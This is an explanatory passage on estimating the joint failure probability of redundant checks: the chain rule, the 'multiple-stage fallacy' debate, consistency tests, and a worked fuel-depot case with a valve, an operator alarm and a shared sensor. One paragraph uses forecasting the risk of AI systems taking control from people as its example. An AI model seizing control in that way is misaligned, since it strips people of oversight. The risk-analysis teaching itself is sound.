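An assessor can avoid assuming either independence or the worst case by estimating how likely each check is to fail given that all the earlier ones have failed, and multiplying these probabilities using the chain rule. This takes one estimate per check and doesn't require a joint distribution in advance.

However, people may adjust the later answers too little. In the earlier example with good and bad conditions, each of the three checks has a marginal failure probability of 0.049, but the correct second and third answers are 0.375 and 0.588. Suppose an assessor allows for some dependence by raising the second answer to 0.1 and the third to 0.15. The resulting estimate of about 0.0007 is still optimistic by a factor of nearly 15, since the true figure is 0.0108.

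Forecasters sometimes estimate the risk of an event, such as AI systems taking control from people, by listing the stages that would have to occur and multiplying their conditional probabilities. Critics call this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and say that the results are systematically too low. If an unlikely first stage does occur, the beliefs that made it seem unlikely are probably wrong, and those beliefs usually influence the later estimates too. People can easily suppose that one event has happened, but find it much harder to revise the rest of their beliefs to fit it. Critics also say that the product leaves out ways the event might happen without one of the listed stages.

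Defenders reply that the chain rule is valid, so any error lies in the estimates. Good forecasters use the method routinely, and there is little systematic evidence that it produces estimates that are too low. The omitted routes may also matter little if the event is very unlikely without the listed stages. Some critics make the same mistake they describe. One gives a forecaster a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the second and so on down to 50% for the sixth, then multiplies these to conclude that the whole estimate has only an 8% chance of being sound. This treats the forecaster's errors as independent, although someone who judges one stage well may also judge the others well.

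The defenders are right about the rule, but the critics have identified a danger for redundant checks. If the dependence is positive, adjusting too little for it makes the product of the probabilities too low. This understates the risk that redundant checks all fail, and overstates the risk that at least one assumption is false when all of them must hold.

Before estimating the probability that a check fails given that earlier checks failed, the assessor can write down what might have caused the earlier failures and estimate the check's failure probability for each cause. The assessor can also test the estimates for consistency by taking the checks in a different order. Suppose an assessor gives check A a failure probability of 0.01 and check B 0.02, then says that B fails with probability 0.3 if A has failed, and A with probability 0.05 if B has failed. The probability that both fail is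 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 starting from A, but 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 starting from B, so at least one of the four estimates must be wrong.

### A worked case

A fuel depot has a valve that should cut off the flow when a tank is nearly full, and an alarm that should prompt an operator to stop the pump. A demand is an occasion when the tank would overflow if neither safeguard worked. The owner will accept an overflow on at most one demand in 1,000. Either safeguard alone can prevent an overflow, so this is a one-is-enough structure, in which positive dependence makes the product rule optimistic.

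The assessor next chooses a composite quantity. Ice can jam the valve, and operators are busier in freezing weather, so the assessor groups past demands by temperature:

| | Freezing | Not freezing | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Valve fails | 0.055 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Operator fails | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

Then the assessor lists causes that the weather does not capture. The valve and the alarm may take their readings from the same level sensor or run on the same power supply. One technician may calibrate both, and the records may give the wrong capacity for the tank. With this list beside them, the three estimates are:

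| Estimate | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.0002 |
| Independent given the weather | 0.000425 |
| Any dependence at all | at most 0.01 |

The first two are within the owner's limit of 0.001, and the third is ten times over it. Grouping by weather does not improve the bound, because the valve is the more reliable safeguard in both kinds of weather.

The decision therefore depends on how closely the failures are related. Since the valve fails on 1% of demands, the risk reaches 0.001 if the operator fails on one in ten of those occasions. That is five times the operator's overall failure rate, but it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06. The weather-based estimate is that the operator fails on about one in 24 of those occasions, which gives a risk of 0.000425. Littlewood and Povyakalo's reasoning allows the threshold to be stated as a level of confidence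 instead. If the marginal probabilities are right whether or not that estimate is too low, the owner can accept the risk only if the assessor is at least 94% confident that it is not too low.

The depot can test the operator's response directly by switching off the valve in drills. If the operator stops the pump in 29 drills in a row, that is fair evidence that the operator's failure rate is below one in ten. About 55% of the drills should take place in freezing weather, since 55% of valve failures do, and the operator should not know when to expect the drills.

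However, switching off the valve by hand leaves the level sensor working, so the drills would never reveal a fault in a sensor that the valve and the alarm share. Somebody has to trace the wiring to find out whether they share one. If they do, and the estimates above do not already include its faults, a sensor that failed on about one demand in 1,700 would by itself use up the rest of the owner's limit.
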